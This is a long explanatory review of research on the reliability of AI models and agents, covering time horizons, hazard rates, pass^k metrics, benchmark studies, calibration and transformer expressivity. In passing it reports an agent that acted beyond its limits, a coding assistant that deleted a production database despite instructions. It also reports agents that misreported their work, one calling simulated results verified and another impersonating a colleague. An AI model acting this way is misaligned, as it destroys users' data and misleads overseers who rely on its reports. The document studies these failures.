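| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

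A model that made one bad move in a hundred, whatever the size of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, would appear to collapse somewhere between five discs and ten. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's results this way. They point out that the models followed the correct procedure for many moves before failing, so the models evidently had the right plan and made a mistake in carrying it out. This would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help.

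Other replies criticised the test itself. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment by Alex Lawsen that lists the AI model Claude Opus as co-author, showed that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, yet Apple had counted them as failures. It also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions were longer than the models could write, and that models did well when asked for a program that would print the moves. In a separate comment, Khan and colleagues likewise blamed the lack of tools. They reported that a model solved a puzzle with tools after declaring it impossible when it could only write text.

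The point about impossible puzzles is correct. The point about length explains less, because the failures began well before the limit. Marcus noted that the Claude model in the test scored below 80% with seven discs and got almost nothing right with eight. Eight discs require 255 moves, which take up only a few thousand tokens. The models' use of programs shows that they could produce the correct procedure, which supports Sinha and colleagues, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out reliably themselves.

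The River Crossing failures are harder to explain away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in a large Hanoi puzzle, but it went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. No single per-step accuracy could produce both results. The Apple researchers suspected that the model had seen few River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, it had probably learned a procedure for Hanoi but not for River Crossing. The Hanoi failures are therefore poor evidence that these early 2025 models couldn't reason. But the River Crossing failures are reasonable evidence that the models' ability to plan depended heavily on familiarity with the puzzle.

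### Measuring tasks in hours

Real work rarely divides into countable steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent about six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a task of that length several times faster than a person would.

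Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results looked much like radioactive decay. An atom of a radioactive element is as likely to decay in the next minute as in any other minute, however long it has lasted. Ord proposed that an agent similarly has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. In the language of statistics, its hazard rate is constant. The success rate on a task of length t is then

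S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T, the half-life, is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. It explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the hypothesis, an agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, since the horizon formula gives a ratio of ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1. This prediction can be tested against METR's data. Ord gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives them for o3 and GPT-5.

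| Model (2025) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 5.5 |

Ord judged the first of these gaps to be within the margin of error. But in all three cases, the agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict.

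### Whether the hazard rate changes during a task

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall timescale, and k determines whether the hazard rate stays constant during the task (k = 1), rises (k > 1) or falls (k < 1). The estimated k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 would make the 80% horizon 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and 0.8 would make it 4.1 times shorter, so the ratios in the table are roughly what the Weibull curve predicts.

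If Ord's revised view is right, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Success rates on very long tasks would then fall more slowly than he had thought, but tasks would have to be much shorter for an agent to complete them with near-certainty. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon; under a Weibull with k = 0.6, it is about 1,160 times as long. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, which are the ones that matter for much useful work. METR doesn't publish them, partly because estimating them would require many more very short tasks.

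A mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce the same curves, even if each kind has a constant hazard rate. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. On tasks that take a person 30 minutes, the agent succeeds at 50% of the hard ones and 96% of the easy ones, or 73% overall. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds at almost none of the hard ones and 71% of the easy ones, or 36% overall. The first half-hour of a task cuts the overall success rate by 27%, but adding another half-hour to a four-hour task cuts it by less than 5%. The decline slows because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones, though from the overall rates alone the agent would seem to become more reliable as it worked.

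Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task, however precisely anyone measures success against task length. METR's data suggest large differences between tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was therefore much closer to model A from the earlier comparison, which always solves the same problems, than to model B, whose success on each problem is a coin toss.

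Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the explanations. If tasks of a given length were all equally hard and GPT-5 solved half of them, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. METR instead reports that GPT-5 consistently solves a third of the tasks, consistently fails a third, and has mixed results on the rest. With an average success rate of one half on the mixed third, both attempts would succeed about 42% of the time. Zhao uses this agreement between runs, which is also the idea behind the pass^k measure, to estimate how much tasks differ in difficulty and correct for it. After this correction, none of the main analyses of METR's data showed a falling hazard rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original dataset, the estimates suggested a rising hazard rate.

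Even this result assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on a small scale. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters received a starting number and two lists, and had to work through them by multiplying and adding, using each result in the next step. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48. A second model, from OpenAI, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps rather than 48. Much of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although for the first model these added just 144 tokens. When Zhao restarted that model from the correct 24th value and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

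In this experiment, the chance of getting a step wrong depended on the size of the task around it, which neither pⁿ nor the half-life formula allows for. In Sinha and colleagues' test, thinking before each answer stopped old mistakes from causing new ones. But both of Zhao's models could reason, and on some problems they still accumulated failures faster in the second half of a long task than in the first. The tasks in these experiments are artificial and the models small, so nobody knows whether strong agents behave the same way on real projects. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

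A half-life is a useful rough summary of an agent's reliability near a 50% success rate, where METR has plenty of data, but it is a poor basis for estimating how long an agent can work with a 1% risk of failure.

### How far the horizons have moved

While researchers argued about the shape of the curve, the 50% horizon kept growing. METR originally estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and revised the doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to about 131. By then the strongest models were solving most of METR's tasks, which made the measurements less exact. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one mistake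 in its statistical model had cut some recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, and it later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the old and new tasks are comparable, the horizon has grown about 27-fold since March 2025, and the chance of failure per minute of human work, in Ord's original terms, has fallen from about 1.2% to 0.04%. This is the strongest evidence against LeCun's pessimism, because it shows developers repeatedly reducing the error rate on work that people would pay for.

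The same model, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, would have a much shorter horizon at 99% reliability. That horizon would be 23 minutes if the hazard rate were constant, and about a minute and a half under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Neither figure is a measurement, but the gap between them shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance at high reliability.

Tasks in a company may also be harder to complete than METR's test tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since people who know a project well would be faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long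 as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison suggests that an agent's horizon on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to its horizon in an ordinary office, but it doesn't show that METR measured anything wrongly, because it uses estimates derived from other benchmark scores.

### Recovery from mistakes

Everything so far has treated a mistake as final, which is the second assumption behind pⁿ. People who do long projects make mistakes constantly and fix most of them. Suppose that a model repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do any lasting harm. Its effective error rate per step is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and its 50% horizon becomes roughly

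H ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

At a step accuracy of 99%, a model that repairs nothing has a horizon of 69 steps. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, its horizon is 693 steps, the same as if its step accuracy had risen to 99.9%. So a developer can lengthen a model's horizon by making it better at noticing mistakes, without making it any less prone to them. (Voting among several attempts and splitting a task into separately checked parts rely on the same arithmetic.)

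Recovery from errors could partly explain why people's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. The people in METR's original tests succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier failures. He also warned that a mixture of more and less skilled people would produce the same pattern, for the same reason that a mixture of easy and hard tasks does.

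*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent failed to recover from a mistake. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The paper then analyses 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find out where the first fatal mistake occurred in each run, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

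The first mistake typically came early, 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Because the agents already had the evidence, better access to information wouldn't have been enough to save most of these runs.

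These percentages are best treated as rough, because a language model, Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators. For 88 of the runs, people had separately marked the decisive mistake, and the first mistake Claude marked was within one step of it in 59% of cases. The two can differ, because a decisive mistake can follow from an earlier one, but many of Claude's annotations could still be wrong.

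The study also covers only failed runs. If an agent noticed the contrary evidence and corrected its mistake, its run probably succeeded and was left out of the sample. The 88% therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore such evidence across all runs, and that rate is likely to be lower. To measure recovery, researchers would also have to count the successful runs in which an agent made a serious mistake and repaired it.

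The agents didn't cause every failure. A search of the wider collection found that in 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had cut off the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Chen and colleagues observe that this software, more than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. That length, the agent's horizon, therefore depends on the whole system, and a short horizon doesn't necessarily reflect poor reasoning.

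The agents tried to recover in 34 of the 95 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. None of these attempts fully removed the original error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the last one, so the agent soon got stuck again in a slightly different way. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have made the same mistake again because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

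## Different answers to the same question

Language models also fail unpredictably on tasks of fixed length. If a user asks the same question again, the answer may change because the decoder samples tokens at random or because the server rounds numbers differently. If the user changes the wording, the model receives a different input, so even a deterministic model may answer differently. Researchers measure both effects in much the same way, by collecting many answers to a repeated or reworded question and counting how often all of them are right.

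### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, whatever happened on the others. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^4 is the chance that all four do. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. If a mathematician can use Lean to pick out the one valid proof among four, pass@4 measures how often they end up with a proof. Pass^4 is more relevant to an airline that lets an agent handle four refund requests with nobody checking.

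Three models with the same average accuracy can differ widely on both measures:

| Success rates across the tasks | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 90% | 99.92% | 70.5% |
| 100% on nine tenths, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

So average accuracy doesn't determine reliability, but it does limit it to a range. If the average is a, pass^k can't be higher than a, because pᵏ is never larger than p. It can't be lower than aᵏ, which is its value when all the tasks are equally hard. The curve pᵏ bends upwards, so spreading the success rates around the same average raises pass^k. The model in the last row has the best pass^4 of the three, but it fails a tenth of the tasks every time.

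Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 score, for succeeding on all eight attempts, was 25%. If the tasks had all been equally hard for GPT-4o, that score would have been 1.9%, so the model must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and poor at others.

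### Elementary questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies pass^k to questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts, which the models answered without tools. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original prompt (the seed) and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or the layout of a picture. The variants test the same skill, but the right answer may differ. One prompt shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

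The main measure is family pass^4, the chance that a model gets 16 out of 16 answers right, with four attempts at each of the four prompts. The researchers took six answers per prompt and calculated how often four of them, drawn at random, would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, the estimate is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six correct answers give 100%, five give 5/15 or 33%, four give 1/15 or 7%, and three or fewer give zero. The researchers multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family, then averaged over the families. A single slip in a family's 24 answers therefore cuts its score to 33%.

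They tested 18 models, including these:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt, all right | Sixteen attempts across a family, all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

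The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

Chance variation between attempts explains little of the drop for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 on single prompts was 97.9%, almost the same as its pass^4 of 97.5%, so repeating a prompt hardly ever changed the outcome. It failed about 11 of the 544 prompts nearly every time. Chance matters more for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, whose pass@4 of 85.4% was about 24 points above its pass^4. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts with mixed results.

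Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the top models solve at least one prompt in almost every family. That conclusion follows only if the four prompts in a family count as one task. A model that fails a variant on all six attempts has shown no sign that it can solve that variant. Astra's remaining failures look more like small gaps in capability than inconsistency.

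Those gaps are also hard to predict from similar questions. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Yet different companies' models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failed attempts between them, compared with 11 across the other three prompts. Either the models share a weakness or the variant is harder than it looks. Human testers answered only the seeds, so we can't tell which from their results. In both cases, checking the answer to such a question with another company's model would be less useful than one might hope.

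### The effect of choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues began with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote similar questions. They kept one of these seed questions only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could answer it, and that a wrong answer would be shocking. A variant of a seed was kept only if at least one of seven models got it wrong at least once. After testing the questions on people and auditing them for ambiguity, they dropped one more variant from each family of variants, either a flawed one or the one that was easiest for the models.

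Scores on such a benchmark don't measure how often models fail at everyday elementary questions, and they almost certainly overstate it. But the filter for seeds mainly removed questions that the models answered almost perfectly. Five models made four attempts each, and one failure was enough to keep a question, so a question that every model answered correctly 97% of the time still had a 46% chance of being kept. Also, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody chose the questions to defeat those models, though the models may share weaknesses with their predecessors. The comparison between models is therefore more trustworthy than the scores.

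The human results make it harder to set a minimum score that any intelligent system should reach. Four people attempted each seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and got 80.3% right. The researchers then removed the seeds that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with those that failed the audit. This raised the figure to 90.8%, which is still lower than the best models' scores. The study didn't ask anyone to answer 16 times, but a person with a 90.8% chance of success on every attempt would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Excluding these models from general intelligence because of their family pass^4 would probably mean excluding most people too.

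The models differ from people in which questions they miss. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. This explains why a model's mistake can look absurd to a person who makes more mistakes overall.

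Most of the mistakes came from visual perception rather than reasoning. Perception errors, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A language model assigned the causes, and a second model agreed in 84% of cases. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. A model can recheck its arithmetic by writing more, but if it has misread a picture, the extra reasoning starts from the same mistake.

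The text questions matter most for higher-order reasoning, and the best models are close to perfect on them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic families. Kelly and colleagues found 132 responses in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

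### New names, new numbers and new wording

*GSM-Symbolic*, published by Apple researchers in 2024, is the best-known evidence that models match patterns without understanding. The researchers turned grade-school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates to generate versions with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers, and it fell by up to 65% when they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem about picking kiwis, the added clause mentioned that five of the fruit were smaller than average, and models subtracted five from the total. The researchers argued that models were imitating the steps of solutions they had seen in training.

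Newer models seem much steadier, although the evidence comes from different questions. Astra's 98.3% score required 16 correct answers across four versions of each mathematical or algorithmic task, so it is unlikely to have merely memorised particular wordings. For each of the top 12 models, pass^4 on the seeds and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had selected both sets for model failure, and because the seeds were themselves new, whereas the *GSM-Symbolic* problems had well-known originals that models could have learned during training.

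Models still sometimes solve the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accept a false premise. These mistakes accounted for 8% of the wrong answers on Google DeepMind's benchmark. In one case, a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had altered. But wrong answers made up only 2% to 7% of the top 12 models' attempts, so such mistakes are now rare even on questions chosen to provoke them. On elementary problems in text, sensitivity to surface details is no longer much evidence that the best models don't understand.

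*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies the weaknesses of models. It first separates plain failures, where a model does badly at a task, from robustness issues, where it appears competent until someone makes a small change. It then divides plain failures into fundamental ones, which stem from how models are built and trained and affect many kinds of task, and limitations in a particular domain.

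Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, illustrate the difference between failure and instability. GPT-3 failed most of them. GPT-4o and o1-mini were unstable, solving many of the standard tests but making mistakes when researchers altered them slightly. A typical test describes a closed container with the wrong label and asks what someone who sees it will think is inside. If the container is transparent, the person can see the contents, so a model that still answers with the label has probably learned the standard puzzle rather than how to work out what someone believes.

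The categories overlap because one describes where a failure comes from and the other describes how it appears. Song and colleagues place sensitivity to the order and framing of information in both, since it has a fundamental source and users experience it as a lack of robustness. The overlap matters when developers decide what to fix, because training a model on the wording it got wrong may fix the failure only for that wording. They also report that biases developers have reduced in one context often come back in another. To find out whether a fix addressed the cause, developers need to test the model on variants they didn't use to make the fix. Many of the survey's examples come from models that are now old, so the classification is likely to stay useful for longer than the examples.

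### Two years of agents

Agents give different answers in more ways than chatbots do, because they can take different actions and spend different amounts of money on the way to a result. Rabanser and colleagues divide their four components of reliability into twelve metrics:

| Component | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
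| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate; confidence separates successes from failures; a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules; how harmful the violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes is the earlier formula, the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if two differ. Coin tosses would still average 0.2, because five tosses sometimes agree by chance.

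The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 to mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times. The study also tested five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and had the agents rate their confidence afterwards.

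Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but in varying order. They handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The proposed explanation is that large models have more ways to approach a task.

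Part of this disappointing trend comes from what the metrics measure. Suppose a task goes from impossible for one generation of models to 90% success for the next. The newer model is less reliable by the consistency measure, which falls from 1 to 0.64, even though its pass^4 rises from zero to 66%. Rabanser and colleagues chose measures that separate reliability from accuracy, which is a sensible way to study behaviour, but a company deciding what to hand over to an agent needs to know how many tasks the agent gets right every time. The robustness metrics have a different flaw. They divide accuracy after a change by accuracy before it, so an agent that solved one half of the tasks in the original wording and the other half in the paraphrase would get a perfect score.

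The researchers acknowledge several limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one software setup per benchmark. A language model judged safety. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more repeatable than they are in normal use. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Accuracy and calibration were better on those 26 than on the full set, so some of the agents' apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark.

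### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving capability doesn't automatically improve reliability, because the two are independent. A highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be dependable within its limits. They are responding to the argument that developers could simply pursue capability and let reliability follow, since a model that solved every task on every attempt would be perfectly consistent and robust.

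Reliability can't stay independent of accuracy as accuracy approaches 100%, because pass^k is never lower than aᵏ, where a is average accuracy. At an average accuracy of 90%, pass^4 could be as low as 65.6%, but at 99.9% it must be at least 99.6%. On elementary questions, the 18 models rank in almost the same order by single-attempt accuracy and by family pass^4. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4% and family pass^4 from 49.7% to 73.7%. If reliability means consistently correct output, more capable models have so far been more reliable.

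The objection is still not a good reason to stop measuring reliability. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of handling a thousand refund requests all correctly could be as low as 37%. A test also measures accuracy only for the wordings and conditions it includes, and accuracy below 100% doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide one disaster among many harmless runs.

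Agents that act unattended need to be more reliable than assistants whose work a person reviews. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's public leaderboard, distinguishes between the two. A 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be enough for a coding assistant, but not for managing a database. The leaderboard also shows that the same agent's scores vary considerably between benchmarks, so a good record in customer service is weak evidence of how well an agent will do research tasks.

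### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

An unreliable model would be much easier to work with if users could tell from its stated confidence which answers to doubt. This requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches the success rate, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

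A model can have the first without the second. Suppose two models each get 70% of their answers right. One always states a confidence of 70%. The other states 95% whenever it is right and 20% whenever it is wrong. The first is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives a user no help in choosing which answers to check. The second is slightly miscalibrated, by 9.5 points on average, yet its user can find every mistake. A third metric, the Brier score, captures both properties. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is

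B = 1 − (1/T) Σₜ (cₜ − yₜ)²

where T is the number of tasks, cₜ is the stated confidence on task t, and yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first model scores 0.79 and the second 0.986.

Models were poorly calibrated in early results on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity's last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass* reports calibration errors above 70%, which means that models were confident in answers that were almost always wrong. The selection of questions inflates this figure, because the organisers accepted only those that leading models had failed. A model's 80% confidence might be justified across a broad set of hard questions, but the model will look very overconfident if it is judged only on the ones it got wrong.

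Rabanser and colleagues, who didn't choose their tasks this way, found that recent models, especially Claude, were noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration). The models' ability to recognise which attempts had failed (discrimination) had generally improved on τ-bench but not on the open-ended tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination is the harder skill, and it is more useful because an agent needs it to decide when to stop and ask for help.

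A model's wording can also express doubt. On the elementary questions, Claude models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedges in correct answers, so the Claude models may have been better at recognising their mistakes or may just hedge more often overall.

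## What theory proves about the limits of model reasoning

Tests measure particular models, and later models may do better. But researchers have proved that some limits hold for every model with a certain design, however it is trained. Each proof applies only to a particular set-up. A task may be impossible for a model that has to answer immediately, but possible for the same model if it can write out its steps or run a program. Many of the proofs also depend on mathematical conjectures that specialists believe but have not proved.

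### The fixed depth of a forward pass

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, and a further calculation then updates each list separately. A layer handles all the tokens at once and uses only the output of the layer below. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out about 60 successive stages of calculation before it produces a token. The number of stages stays the same for a longer prompt, although each stage involves more work.

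Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first and second cups, then the second and third, gives BCADE. Doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CABDE. Because the order of the swaps matters, the obvious method is to update the arrangement after each one, which takes one step per swap. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while a model's number of layers is fixed.

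Some questions about the cups, such as whether the number of swaps is odd or even, need only a count, and a model with a fixed number of layers can count. With three or four cups, the whole problem reduces to a fixed number of counting stages. Nobody knows how to do this with five or more cups.

Complexity theorists describe the difference using circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, using gates that can take a majority vote. In the class NC¹, the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, draw on their earlier proof that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, because a method for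 solving it would give a method for every other problem in the class. One pass therefore can't follow five cups through sequences of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most specialists expect them to be different, but no one has proved it.

The proof allows the precision of the model's numbers to increase slowly with the length of the input. If the precision is fixed, the limit is stricter and doesn't rely on a conjecture. The model then can't even compute in one pass whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

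Trained models seem to use the pairing method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internal calculations of models trained on such rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring moves in progressively larger groups. Others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combined moves in the same way. The researchers found no sign of models following the moves one at a time.

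He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many successive rearrangements of five objects small transformers could track in one pass. In sequences of up to 128 rearrangements, models with two layers tracked about 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The theorem implies that a model with any fixed number of layers will fail at some sequence length. Commercial models have many more layers than the ones tested, so the theorem doesn't show that they will fail at everyday lengths.

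### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to handle one swap at a time, because each pass can start from what earlier passes wrote. Researchers trained small models to do this, and the models got every sequence right. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among the task's 60 possible answers.

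The same researchers gave the problem in words to open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-32B, was right 62% of the time with four rearrangements and 29% with eight. When filler replaced its chain of thought, it scored 3% or less. These low scores show that the models hadn't learned to solve the problem in one pass, but don't establish that one pass couldn't solve it. Without a chain, the models did equally badly on similar problems that one pass can in principle solve, and four rearrangements are far too few to exhaust a large model's layers.

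How much a chain helps depends on its length. For an input of length n, Merrill and Sabharwal's results and those in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give this picture:

| Length of the chain | What some transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n tokens | Anything that requires remembering one of a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
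| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in that kind of time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

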